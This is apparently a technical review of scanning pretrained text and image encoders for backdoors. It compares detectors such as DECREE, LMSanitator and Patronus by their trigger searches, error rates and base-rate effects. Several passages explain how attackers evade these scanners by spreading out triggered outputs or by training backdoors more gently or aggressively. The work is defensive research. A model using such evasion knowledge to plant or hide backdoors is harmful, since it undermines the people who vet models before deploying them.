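Scanning a downloaded encoder requires no labels or downstream task, but the defender has to know which trigger to insert. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger, because attackers choose words that almost never occur in it. Even if a trigger appears in two of a defender's 2,000 sentences, only one of the 1,999,000 sentence pairs will have nearly identical outputs, so the average similarity will barely change.

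A defender can easily miss a collapse. Zhao and colleagues planted six POR-1 triggers, short strings such as "dh" and "vo", in a BERT. Each trigger has an S2 (the similarity between different texts with the same trigger) of at least 0.9992. Zhao and colleagues then searched the same encoder for triggers among whole English words. The eight best candidates, including "flabbergasted", "vilify" and "intricate", had an S2 between 0.70 and 0.73 and an S1 (the similarity between a text with the word and the same text without it) of at least 0.96. On a clean BERT, the search returned words with an S2 of 0.68 to 0.69 and a similar S1, so it classified the backdoored encoder as clean.

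### Trying every token

The simplest remedy is to try everything. BERT's standard lower-case vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so inserting each of them into 32 sentences takes

$$30{,}522 \times 32 = 976{,}704$$

passes through the encoder. Wei and colleagues timed a BERT-base classifier on a consumer graphics card and needed 8.4 seconds for 1,000 texts, processed one at a time. At that speed, the scan would take a little over two hours, and processing the texts in batches would shorten it. Their own search for all the target vectors in a BERT-base encoder took nearly three and a half hours on the same hardware.

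So an exhaustive scan of single tokens is practical, and it can't miss a token the way a search can. It could also take much less compute. The triggers in the POR-1 example score above 0.999 and the harmless words below 0.74, so two sentences per token would be enough to rule out nearly all of the vocabulary. The defender would use short sentences, because a single trigger may not work in a long one.

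Testing every possible trigger becomes impractical when triggers can have more than one token. There are about 932 million ordered pairs of tokens, and testing each on 32 sentences takes about 30 billion passes, or eight years at the speed above. Even if batching made the encoder fifty times faster, the scan would take two months. Zhao and colleagues tested the trigger "Heterogenous", which BERT splits into four tokens ("het", "##ero", "##gen" and "##ous"), and there are about $8.7 \times 10^{17}$ sequences of that length.

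Testing parts of a trigger separately might help. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that a small part of a long trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, but Shen and colleagues found that "u" had no effect when the trigger was "uw".

A defender can also limit the scan to a list of real words. With 7,000 words and 32 sentences, the scan takes 224,000 passes, or about half an hour. TABDet works through its list of phrases in much the same way. But a list covers only the triggers on it, and an attacker can easily invent a string that isn't.

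### Collapse at low cost

A trigger search starts with an arbitrary insertion, measures how much the encoder's outputs agree, and then changes the insertion to increase that agreement. The defender needs no label because the search optimizes agreement between outputs, whereas the label-based scanners optimize a classifier's prediction for one label.

For image encoders, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, developed a search of this kind called DECREE. The trigger in an image is usually a small patch. They took 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and measured the mean cosine similarity between them:

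| Image encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The patch reduces the variance, measured as $1 - S_2$, by 9% in the clean encoder and by a factor of 79 in the backdoored encoder, so the collapse looks much the same as in text.

However, high similarity alone is not a sign of a backdoor. If a patch covers the whole image, all the images become identical and even a clean encoder gives them the same output. The same is true of text. Imagine an encoder that simply averages the vectors of the words. Suppose that the averages for different texts of $n$ words have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that we insert $k$ copies of a word whose vector also has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest. The similarity between two texts is then

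$$S_2 = \frac{k^2}{n^2 + k^2}.$$

In texts of 20 words, one inserted word gives an S2 of 0.002, seven give 0.11, and 200 give 0.99. Real encoders don't weigh all words equally, but any encoder's outputs will agree if the insertion makes up enough of the input. The sign of a backdoor is that a very small change causes this collapse.

DECREE therefore fixes the amount of agreement and minimises the cost. For each pixel, a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original a pattern $p$ replaces:

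$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

The search looks for the mask and pattern with the smallest total $\sum m$ that bring the mean similarity between images above 0.99. If this total is less than a tenth of the largest possible size, DECREE reports a backdoor. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that remains. Minimising that share would make the patch as large as possible, so the version above must be what they intended.)

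In tests on 444 encoders, DECREE flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed all had captions as their targets. Feng and colleagues explain that such an attack uses several captions at once, which leaves the triggered outputs less concentrated. It makes sense that a looser cluster needs a larger patch to reach the same similarity.

DECREE also worked without the encoder's original training images. Feng and colleagues searched some encoders using images from an unrelated dataset and still found clearly smaller patches for the backdoored ones. This is expected if the trigger overrides the rest of the image, because the choice of image then hardly matters.

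Label-based scanning depended much more on the choice of data. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one, and scanned each with two label-based methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Both methods flagged the digit classifier but missed the ones for traffic signs and everyday objects. A defender would have had to guess the attacker's target to pick the right task. Training a classifier also took more than an hour, while DECREE scanned an encoder in 15 to 20 seconds.

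An attacker can try to evade the search by making triggered inputs collapse less. Feng and colleagues trained one encoder with a penalty on the similarity between triggered images' embeddings. The smallest patch the search found grew to 0.14 of the maximum size, above DECREE's detection threshold of 0.1, but the attack success rate (ASR) on a later task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Wei and colleagues' scattering test on text encoders shows a similar trade-off, though the image attack kept more of its strength while evading detection. The image result comes from only one encoder and one penalty setting.

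The result also depends on how the search measures trigger size. DECREE assumes that the trigger is small, and Feng and colleagues report that it may fail when the trigger is spread over the whole image.

### Searching over vectors

DECREE can't search for text triggers because it relies on changing pixels a little at a time. An optimiser can't move gradually from "click" to "cf", because a small step away from one token's embedding usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token.

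LMSanitator accepts such vectors. The layers of an encoder can process any vector of the right length, so Wei and colleagues skip the lookup that turns tokens into embeddings and optimise the embeddings directly. One run of the search works as follows:

1. Take two copies of the suspect encoder and freeze the weights of both.
2. Run the same batch of ordinary sentences through both copies. In one of them, insert seven adjustable vectors at a random point in each sentence.
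3. Measure how far the insertion has moved the outputs (the distance) and how much they differ from one text to another (the diversity).
4. Adjust the seven vectors to increase the distance and reduce the diversity, and repeat.
5. If the distance is large enough at the end, save the output as a candidate target vector.

The objective is to minimise

$$-\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x \oplus p),\, f(x)\big) \;-\; \mathrm{Entropy},$$

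where $p$ stands for the seven vectors, MSE is the mean squared error between the two copies' outputs, and high entropy means that the outputs in the batch are alike. A further term steers later runs away from target vectors that earlier runs have found. Each run starts from the embeddings of seven real tokens, taken from a different part of the vocabulary. Wei and colleagues chose seven because most words consist of one to three tokens, which leaves room for a trigger of up to three words.

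The search finds the output that a trigger produces but does not identify the trigger. This is enough for someone who only wants to decide whether to use the encoder.

It often takes many runs to find anything. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so most starting points give the optimiser little idea of which way to go. With one target vector planted in RoBERTa-large, only about one run in 20 succeeded. For a yes-or-no verdict, Wei and colleagues make 30 runs. If each has an independent chance of one in 20, all 30 will fail with a probability of

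$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

In tests on RoBERTa-large encoders with a single target vector, LMSanitator missed 23% of those with one-word triggers and 20% of those with phrase triggers. The close match may be partly luck, since the one-in-20 figure may come from an earlier version of the search. But it suggests that these misses were simply failed searches, and that more runs would have found many of the backdoors.

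The trigger's embedding may also affect how hard a backdoor is to find. In RoBERTa-large, LMSanitator found fewer of the backdoors that had rare words as triggers. Wei and colleagues suspect that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so the optimiser has to move further to reach them.

An attacker might instead choose a trigger that is common in the defender's sentences. The copy without the insertion would then already output the target vector for many of them, so the search could not increase the distance much. Wei and colleagues found no drop in detection with frequent words, but they tested phrases made of these words because the attack didn't work with single ones. A phrase made of common words can still be rare, so the test doesn't show what happens when the defender's text contains the trigger.

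### Why moving the outputs is not enough

The distance threshold is easy to pass. In most of their settings, Wei and colleagues accept a mean squared difference of 0.1 or 0.2 per coordinate. A POR target vector consists of $+1$s and $-1$s. If $a$ is a clean output with $d$ coordinates, the difference between it and the target $v$ is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_n (v_n - a_n)^2 = 1 + \frac{1}{d}\sum_n a_n^2 - \frac{2}{d}\sum_n v_n a_n.$$

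If the target's signs are unrelated to those of the clean output, the last sum roughly cancels out and the difference is at least about 1. The insertion therefore has to move the outputs much less than a successful POR trigger would.

Clean encoders also pass this threshold, because the search can push their outputs far away without making them alike. Seven vectors that never appeared in training can disturb an encoder in many ways, and the disturbance can differ from text to text. To make the outputs alike, the seven vectors must also cancel the effect of all the other words. Ordinary pretraining does not encourage this behaviour, since it rewards outputs that carry information about the text, but an attacker deliberately trains it into a backdoored encoder.

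LMSanitator therefore discards every candidate whose outputs are too diverse. Wei and colleagues noticed that the distance grows first and that the diversity falls mostly in the last two passes over the data. Stopping the search as soon as the outputs had moved would probably make it hard to tell a clean encoder from a backdoored one.

A second filter checks the values in the seven vectors. LMSanitator drops the candidate if any coordinate falls outside the range of values in the encoder's embedding table. Without this limit, the optimiser could force the outputs to agree by using extreme vectors that no text could produce, which would be like covering the whole image with a patch. Together, the limits on the number of inserted vectors and on their values ensure that only a small change to the input is needed to cause the collapse.

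The limit is fairly loose, however. A vector can have every coordinate within the allowed range and still be far from any token, because 30,522 tokens fill very little of a 768-dimensional space. A candidate that passes both filters shows that some set of seven vectors collapses the outputs, but there may be no text that someone could type with the same effect, so the search can still flag a clean encoder.

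LMSanitator also finds collapses that the attacker did not plan. In one encoder, it returned a target vector that matched none of the six planted ones. Wei and colleagues traced it to two triggers, "qt" and "pt", because inserting both into a text produced nearly the same output. Seven vectors are enough to imitate two short triggers at once. A defender who finds such a vector is still right to conclude that the encoder has a backdoor, but can't reliably infer the number of triggers from the number of target vectors.

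### Searching over real words

The search in Zhao and colleagues' Patronus returns actual tokens or words. It starts with eight random candidate triggers and builds nine groups of texts, one with each candidate inserted and one with no insertion. It then minimises essentially the same contrastive loss that Du and colleagues use to plant UOR backdoors.

A UOR attacker changes the encoder's weights until the outputs for each fixed trigger form a tight, separate cluster, whereas the defender keeps the weights fixed and searches for words that produce such clusters. A low loss requires a high S2, a low S1, and candidates whose outputs differ from each other. The last requirement should stop all eight candidates from ending up on the same trigger, although the search of the POR-1 encoder still returned "xx" twice.

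To decide which word to try next, Patronus calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the current candidate $t$. The predicted effect of replacing $t$ with another token $w$ is

$$(e_w - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L},$$

where $e_w$ and $e_t$ are the two tokens' embeddings. One gradient thus gives an estimate for the whole vocabulary, while an exhaustive scan has to run the encoder for every token. The formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, which is a crude assumption for tokens that lie far apart. Patronus therefore only uses it to draw up a shortlist of five replacements for each candidate, and it measures the real loss for these. It keeps the three best combinations of candidates as it goes, so updating all eight takes at most 120 trials. Later rounds exclude the triggers it has already found.

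An unrestricted search over token sequences would mostly produce combinations that are not words. For triggers longer than one token, Patronus uses a list of 7,000 words, each stored as up to six tokens, and replaces whole words. This makes searching for long triggers feasible, but it is probably also why the word search missed the POR-1 backdoor, since strings such as "dh" and "vo" are unlikely to be on a list of English words. The token search of the same encoder returned all six triggers and one harmless word, "housemates".

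Zhao and colleagues recommend running both a token search and a word search. In their tests, the token search never found POR backdoors with whole words as triggers, and the word search never found those with short tokens. For NeuBA, the mismatched search still detected the backdoor in three of four encoders. They do not explain the difference. NeuBA may respond to a wider range of insertions than POR, but their experiments don't test this.

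A search always returns its best candidates, even if the encoder is clean, so Patronus checks each one by inserting it into ordinary texts. It confirms a candidate as a trigger only if S1 is below 0.4 and S2 is above 0.9. In the POR-1 encoder, it confirms the six real triggers and rejects "housemates".

The limit on S1 assumes that the target vector lies far from clean outputs, as it does for POR and NeuBA. But an attacker could tie the trigger to the output for a real sentence, as in BadCSE. S1 would then be about as high as the similarity between any two clean texts, which was 0.69 in the backdoored BERT that Zhao and colleagues measured, and Patronus would reject the trigger even if S2 were 1. Raising the limit to between that baseline and the roughly 0.9 typical of harmless words should avoid this mistake. Attacks on image encoders commonly use a real picture as the target, and the clean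 outputs surround the collapsed ones. DECREE doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't measure how far the outputs have moved.

### A label-based search on the same encoders

Wei and colleagues compared LMSanitator with PICCOLO, one of the label-based scanners. They planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 encoders. For PICCOLO, they trained a head on the four topics of AG News and made five searches for each topic. For LMSanitator, they also made 20 searches per encoder, without a head.

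| Encoder | LMSanitator: true target vectors found | LMSanitator: searches that converged | PICCOLO: searches that converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| ALBERT-base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT-large | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-base | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| XLNet-base | 2 | 20 | 1 |
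| XLNet-large | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| ERNIE-2.0-base | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| ERNIE-2.0-large | 2 | 2 | 0 |

PICCOLO converged in eight of 240 searches and never found a true trigger. LMSanitator converged in 93 and found at least one true target vector in every encoder. It found 33 of the 72 target vectors that Wei and colleagues had planted, so 20 searches are usually enough to detect a backdoor but not to find all its target vectors.

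The eight results from PICCOLO were adversarial examples, strings that change the label without being triggers. PICCOLO is open to this error because its objective is based on labels. A four-class head reduces an output of 768 or 1,024 coordinates to four scores, so very different outputs can get the same label. A string that gets every article labeled "sports" satisfies a label-based search, even if the outputs vary as much as those of ordinary sports articles. LMSanitator would reject that string because its outputs vary so much.

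PICCOLO also had trouble converging. Wei and colleagues plotted its loss around a true trigger and found that the valley was much narrower for a POR backdoor than for an ordinary one, and was surrounded by steep peaks. They add that the optimisation is harder because PICCOLO puts extra layers in front of the encoder to represent words.

The comparison favours LMSanitator in some ways. PICCOLO had to find the exact trigger, while LMSanitator only had to find the vector that the trigger produces, and it could use inputs that no real text contains. Wei and colleagues, who ran the comparison themselves, also removed the PICCOLO step that looks for a backdoor in the classifier's head, because here there was none. That step filters the results after the search, so removing it shouldn't have prevented PICCOLO from finding a trigger. The comparison is good evidence that agreement between outputs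 is an easier objective for these backdoors than a label. It is weaker evidence on whether a search over real words would do as well, and Patronus is the more relevant test of that.

### A collapse that nobody planted

*Assimilation Matters* takes label-free scanning to the text encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The defender doesn't know the training data, the trigger, the target or any later classifier, and again has to work with words, which can't be changed gradually. The researchers report that OpenAI's official CLIP contains a feature that behaves like a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

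A scan that finds such a feature has still found a weakness that an attacker could use. But the same result in an encoder from an unknown uploader would look like sabotage, so a defender needs other evidence, such as a clean copy of the same model, to tell whether someone tampered with the encoder.

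## How well collapse separates backdoored from clean encoders

A scan for collapse can wrongly flag a clean encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, or miss a backdoored one. Measuring how often each error happens requires many encoders already known to be clean or backdoored. Wei and colleagues assembled such a set to test LMSanitator, and Zhao and colleagues did the same for Patronus.

### LMSanitator on 960 models

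Half of the 960 models were backdoored. Wei and colleagues trained 30 backdoored models for each combination of four encoders and four attacks. The encoders were the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The attacks were POR and NeuBA on [CLS], BToP on [MASK], and the version of POR that attacks every ordinary token. Each backdoored model had six triggers from a random pool of 200 words and two-word phrases. LMSanitator searched each of the 960 models 30 times and reported a backdoor if any search found a target vector that passed its filters. It classified 891 models (92.8%) correctly.

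| Encoder | [CLS]: false alarms | [CLS]: misses | [MASK]: false alarms | [MASK]: misses | Ordinary tokens: false alarms | Ordinary tokens: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
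| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| All four | 24 of 240 | 20 of 240 | 4 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 120 |

At [CLS], LMSanitator raised 24 false alarms in 240 clean cases (10%) and missed 20 of 240 backdoored models (8.3%). NeuBA accounts for 18 of these misses and POR for only two. At [MASK], there were five errors in 240 cases. At the ordinary tokens, false alarms almost disappeared, but LMSanitator missed 13 of the 30 backdoored RoBERTa-large models, which is not much better than tossing a coin. (The published accuracy for ordinary tokens in RoBERTa-base is 93.3%, but one error in 60 would give 98.3%. The overall 92.8% agrees with the error counts.)

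Large encoders account for 35 of the 40 misses. Wei and colleagues conclude that searches converge less easily in larger models and recommend running more searches on them. If every search of a RoBERTa-large model backdoored with the ordinary-token attack has the same independent chance of success, missing 13 of 30 models after 30 searches each implies a chance of about one in 36 per search. At that rate, 108 searches per model would reduce the misses to 5%. Thirty searches of this encoder took 16 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so 108 would take about an hour.

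But every further search adds another chance of a false alarm. If the 10% rate at [CLS] came from independent searches, doubling their number would raise it to 19%. Wei and colleagues also suggest fewer searches for small encoders, because they consider false alarms more likely there. Their counts don't support this, since the base encoders had 13 false alarms, all in RoBERTa-base, and the large ones had 16.

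LMSanitator's false-alarm rates are less certain than they would be with 480 unrelated clean models, because all 480 are variants of four encoders. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each original encoder on six classification datasets, with 20 random seeds for each dataset. The false-alarm rate at [CLS] ranges from zero for BERT-base to 15% for RoBERTa-base, and a fifth encoder could have a higher rate than any of the four.

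The clean models also differ from a fresh download because they have been fine-tuned. Training a classifier draws the [CLS] vectors of each class together, so an insertion that pushes every text into one class could make the outputs look collapsed. This may be why most false alarms occurred at [CLS]. If so, LMSanitator would raise fewer false alarms on encoders that haven't been fine-tuned, but the test can't confirm this.

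### Patronus and its two thresholds

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored encoders from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and XLNet. They planted the backdoors with NeuBA and the two layouts of POR. Half the encoders had short tokens as triggers, and the other half had whole words. One round of the search found at least one trigger in 435 of the encoders (99.8%). The exception was a DeBERTa encoder with NeuBA token triggers, so the detection rate was 98.3% for DeBERTa and 100% for every other family.

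Patronus raised no false alarm on 15 clean encoders, one for each model and size in the study. Fifteen is a small number for this purpose. If the true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 15 independent cases is $(1-p)^{15}$, and setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of what the data allow:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18.$$

Patronus raised no false alarms on 15 clean encoders, so its false-alarm rate is below about 18% with 95% confidence. A scanner with LMSanitator's 10% rate at [CLS] would also raise none on 15 clean encoders about one time in five. Patronus probably raises fewer false alarms than LMSanitator, since it has to find a word that collapses the outputs, while LMSanitator may use vectors that no text can produce. However, the clean encoders in this test were the original ones, which may be less likely to cause false alarms than fine-tuned classifiers.

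The detection rule requires an S1 below 0.4 and an S2 above 0.9. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a random mixture of ordinary words and real triggers, and it classified 98.7% correctly. They chose the thresholds on the same mixture, which would normally inflate the accuracy, but this matters little here because accuracy stayed above 97% for any S1 threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and any S2 threshold from 0.85 to 0.95.

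The same thresholds classified 95.3% of candidates correctly in GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests the separation is not limited to BERT-like encoders, though the rule made more than three times as many errors on GPT-Neo.

These percentages are for single words, but the verdict on an encoder depends on several words. One round of the search returns eight candidates. If all the errors were harmless words mistaken for triggers, and were independent, an error rate of 1.3% per word would cause false alarms on 10% of clean encoders, and GPT-Neo's 4.7% would cause them on 32%. The real rates should be lower because some of the errors are presumably missed triggers, though Zhao and colleagues do not say how many.

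### Finding one trigger and finding them all

A mail provider deciding whether to use an encoder needs to find only one trigger. If it wants to keep a backdoored encoder and block the triggers, it has to find all of them, which is much harder.

The difference is large in Patronus. On a smaller set of ten BERT and XLNet encoders, one round of the search found only 46% of the POR-1 triggers, 67% of the POR-2 triggers and 71% of the NeuBA triggers. Yet one round was enough to catch almost every encoder in the main test, because each had six triggers. If the search finds each trigger independently with a probability of 0.46, it misses all six with a probability of

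$$0.54^6 \approx 0.025.$$

With a single trigger, it would miss the backdoor 54% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because triggers in the same encoder are probably not independent, but an attacker who plants one trigger could be caught much less often than 99.8% of the time. Such an attacker gives up the choice between labels. Zhao and colleagues report no detection rates for encoders with fewer than six triggers.

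Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on backdoors with only one or two triggers. In BERT, it found all 240. In RoBERTa-large, it found about four-fifths of the backdoors with one trigger and 83% to 93% of those with two. For comparison, it detected 28 of the 30 RoBERTa-large models with six POR triggers on [CLS].

Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 LMSanitator searches on each of 42 backdoored models they had built from 12 encoders. The searches found 239 of the 252 planted target vectors, or 94.8%. Stopping after 200 searches in a row without a new vector would still have found 228. LMSanitator uses a term that steers later searches away from vectors it has already found. Without that term, 1,000 searches of BERT-base found only two different vectors, while the full version found three in 53 searches.

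They also scanned the two NeuBA encoders that Zhang and colleagues had published on Hugging Face, and found all six target vectors in the RoBERTa and five of six in the BERT. Shen and colleagues had measured low success rates for five of the BERT's six triggers, so LMSanitator must have found the vectors of at least four of these. A backdoor that does little harm in one later classifier can therefore still show up clearly in a scan of the encoder. These are the only two models in either study that someone other than the testers had backdoored, and they too came from researchers.

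With five rounds, Patronus found 99% to 100% of token triggers, depending on the attack, and 77% to 86% of word triggers. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a word consists of several tokens, so the backdoor may respond to several combinations of them. Second, the search can adjust those tokens only indirectly, through its list of words.

On the same encoders, Patronus reports that LMSanitator found 90% to 93% of token triggers and 61% to 76% of word triggers, after 100 rounds that took longer in every case. However, Patronus tested its own rebuilt version of LMSanitator, which searches for tokens and words, while the original searches over vectors. The comparison shows that Patronus has the better search over words, but not how the original LMSanitator would have done on these encoders.

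### Ordinary text is enough

A defender can find these backdoors without the text the attacker used. Zhao and colleagues planted triggers using WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and then used Patronus to search for them with either the same corpus or CC-News, a collection of news articles. The table shows the share of planted triggers that Patronus found.

| Attack | Search with WikiText-2 (the attacker's corpus) | Search with CC-News |
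|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 91.67% | 83.33% |
| POR-1 | 87.50% | 83.33% |
| POR-2 | 83.33% | 87.50% |

Each difference amounts to only about one trigger, since the ten encoders had 60 triggers in total, 24 for each version of POR and 12 for NeuBA. The search found about 52 of the 60 with the attacker's corpus and 51 with the news articles. It took about 40% longer with the news articles, perhaps because the texts were longer. The choice of text matters little once a trigger overrides the rest of the input, as with DECREE's unrelated images.

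LMSanitator's results suggest the same. Wei and colleagues always searched with Wikipedia sentences, while the NeuBA attack uses BookCorpus, a collection of books. LMSanitator still found 11 of the 12 target vectors in the published NeuBA encoders. However, in the large test it missed more NeuBA models than POR models, and POR uses Wikipedia text. The difference in corpus could have contributed to this, but so could the attack itself. Wei and colleagues suspect that some clean sentences activate NeuBA's backdoor by themselves, which would make it harder for a search to move the outputs away from their starting point.

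All of these corpora contain edited English prose. If an encoder is built for biomedical text, short chat messages or another language, its clean outputs might be crowded together on Wikipedia sentences if those sentences are unlike its training text. Neither group tested this. The comparison of corpora also covers only the triggers that Patronus found in backdoored encoders, so it doesn't show whether changing the text would produce more false alarms on clean ones.

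### Flagged words that nobody planted

Even in backdoored encoders, many of the tokens and words that Patronus flags are not triggers the attacker planted. Planted triggers made up 41% of the flagged tokens and 83% of the flagged words, or 53% overall.

Both groups attribute such findings to combinations of triggers. Wei and colleagues traced one unplanned vector to two triggers inserted together, and Zhao and colleagues report that the outputs for unplanned words resemble the combined outputs of several triggers. Six triggers can form 15 pairs and many larger groups, so combinations could outnumber the planted triggers.

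The explanation works better for LMSanitator, whose seven inserted vectors can imitate two triggers at once, than for a single token, which can't contain two triggers. The resemblance shows where the token's output ends up, but not why training the encoder on other tokens would have moved it there. Perhaps the training changed the encoder's response to more tokens than the attacker intended, such as those with similar embeddings. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the extra words as triggers that attackers plant unintentionally.

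The unplanned words do no harm when the goal is to decide whether the encoder is backdoored, because it really is. They may help, since a search can succeed by finding any of them. They matter more in a filter that blocks messages containing flagged words. If such a word does collapse the outputs, the rest of the message wouldn't affect the classifier's answer, and blocking the message is reasonable. But some of these words may be common in legitimate mail, so a provider would have to check how often each one changes the classifier's answer. Zhao and colleagues don't report this for the unplanned words.

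### Which backdoors the tests left out

Wei and colleagues counted only backdoored models whose training loss had fully converged, discarding the rest and training replacements until they had 30. Leaving out failed attacks makes sense, because they would count as misses even though there was little to find. But a backdoor can be useful to an attacker before its loss has fully converged, and a half-trained one probably has looser clusters, like the harmful encoders that LMSanitator mostly missed in the scattering test. Zhao and colleagues left out only four encoders in which the attack had failed.

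LMSanitator's settings also came from backdoored models. For each of the four encoders, Wei and colleagues built five more models with BToP backdoors and used them to adjust the learning rate and thresholds. The required distance between triggered and clean outputs, for example, ranges from 0.1 for RoBERTa-large to 0.5 for RoBERTa-base. A defender with an unfamiliar encoder would have to find a clean copy, plant backdoors in it and repeat the tuning, or else guess the settings.

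Tuning LMSanitator on BToP may have made it better at detecting that attack than others. It missed one of the 120 models backdoored with BToP but 39 of the 360 backdoored with other attacks. This doesn't prove the tuning was responsible, because BToP could be easier to detect. The tuning also did not prevent false alarms, since RoBERTa-base had the strictest distance and diversity thresholds of the four encoders and still the most false alarms.

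Patronus does not need separate thresholds for each encoder, but its detection rate depends on whether the search matches the type of trigger. When Zhao and colleagues searched for token triggers among words, or for word triggers among tokens, they detected only three of 12 backdoored BERT encoders. Running both searches solves this problem for the triggers in this test, but it gives two chances of a false alarm.

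It doesn't solve the problem for every trigger, because the word search can return only words from its list of 7,000. Most of the planted words that it found, such as "pulchritude" or "solipsism", must have been on that list, but a real attacker has no reason to choose from it. Both searches could miss even the familiar trigger "cf" in the version of BERT that Wei and colleagues used. "cf" isn't an English word, and that version splits it into two tokens, so the token search would find it only if one of them worked alone.

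The reported rates are for NeuBA, POR and, for LMSanitator only, BToP. Neither group tested encoders backdoored with UOR, which trains the target vectors instead of fixing them in advance, or with BadPre, which may not fully collapse the [CLS] vector. UOR should be a good match for Patronus, since both use almost the same contrastive loss, but nobody has measured this.

### How hard the attacker trains

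An attacker can also evade some detectors without a special loss, by training the backdoor for longer or shorter than usual. Yan and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, with backdoors tied to one label. In the standard attack, the attacker inserted the trigger into 3% of the training texts and stopped training when the attack success rate reached 70%. The conservative version used 0.5% of the texts and half the learning rate, with the same stopping rule. The aggressive version used 3% of the texts and five times the learning rate, and trained for 200 passes over the data.

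The three versions were compared across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, for a total of 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use the label to search for a trigger. The third classified models by simple statistics of the weights in each layer, and in one case its detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

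Yan and colleagues looked more closely at a sentence-triggered backdoor in the hate-speech classifier. With conservative training, a search could still follow the slope of the loss, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after standard training, so a scanner that reached the trigger would probably not have recognised it as a backdoor. With aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat in a wide area around the trigger, so the search had almost nothing to guide it there.

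None of these models was a task-agnostic encoder, and none of the detectors looked for collapse, so the detection rates don't apply here. The two mechanisms might still apply, in different ways. Conservative training would leave an encoder's triggered outputs further from their target and more spread out. S2 might then fall below 0.9 even if the defender had the exact trigger, and LMSanitator's stricter diversity threshold would reject the candidate at an even smaller spread. This training would also weaken the attacker's control over the label.

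Aggressive training could instead produce an extremely tight cluster, with an S2 close to 1, but only for the exact trigger. This would hide the backdoor from a gradient-based search, although the collapse would be just as easy to measure. Trying every token in turn would still find a single-token trigger, because that scan doesn't use gradients. Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues report no tests with deliberately gentle or prolonged training, so detection rates may be lower than they report against an attacker who experiments with training.

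### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

In LMSanitator's test, half the models had a backdoor. Among the encoders that people actually download, the share is unknown but surely much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one encoder in 100 has a backdoor on [CLS]. LMSanitator detects 220 of 240 such backdoors, or 91.7%, and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean encoders. The probability that a flagged encoder is backdoored is then

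$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.917}{0.01 \times 0.917 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.08.$$

In a collection of 10,000 encoders, 100 of them backdoored, the scan would flag about 92 of the backdoored encoders and 990 of the clean ones. About 11 out of 12 flagged encoders would be clean, even though the detector was right in more than 90% of the [CLS] cases in the test.

A defender who doesn't know which output the attacker chose has to scan the other positions as well. If false alarms at [CLS], [MASK] and the ordinary tokens were independent, about 14% of clean encoders would set off at least one. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends heavily on where the encoder comes from. If one in five encoders from a suspicious source had a backdoor, about 70% of those that set off an alarm at [CLS] would be backdoored.

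Testing Patronus on 15 clean encoders reveals very little about how often its alarms would be right. Every alarm would be right if its false-alarm rate were zero, but only about 5% would be right if the rate were at its upper limit of 18% and one encoder in 100 had a backdoor. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require testing 299 clean encoders without a false alarm, and even at that rate about half of the alarms would be wrong.

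A negative result is easier to interpret, at least for attacks like those tested. With LMSanitator's rates at [CLS], passing the scan lowers the probability that an encoder contains such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.09%. If the scanner missed an attack as often as it missed the ordinary-token backdoors in RoBERTa-large, passing would lower the probability only to about 0.4%.
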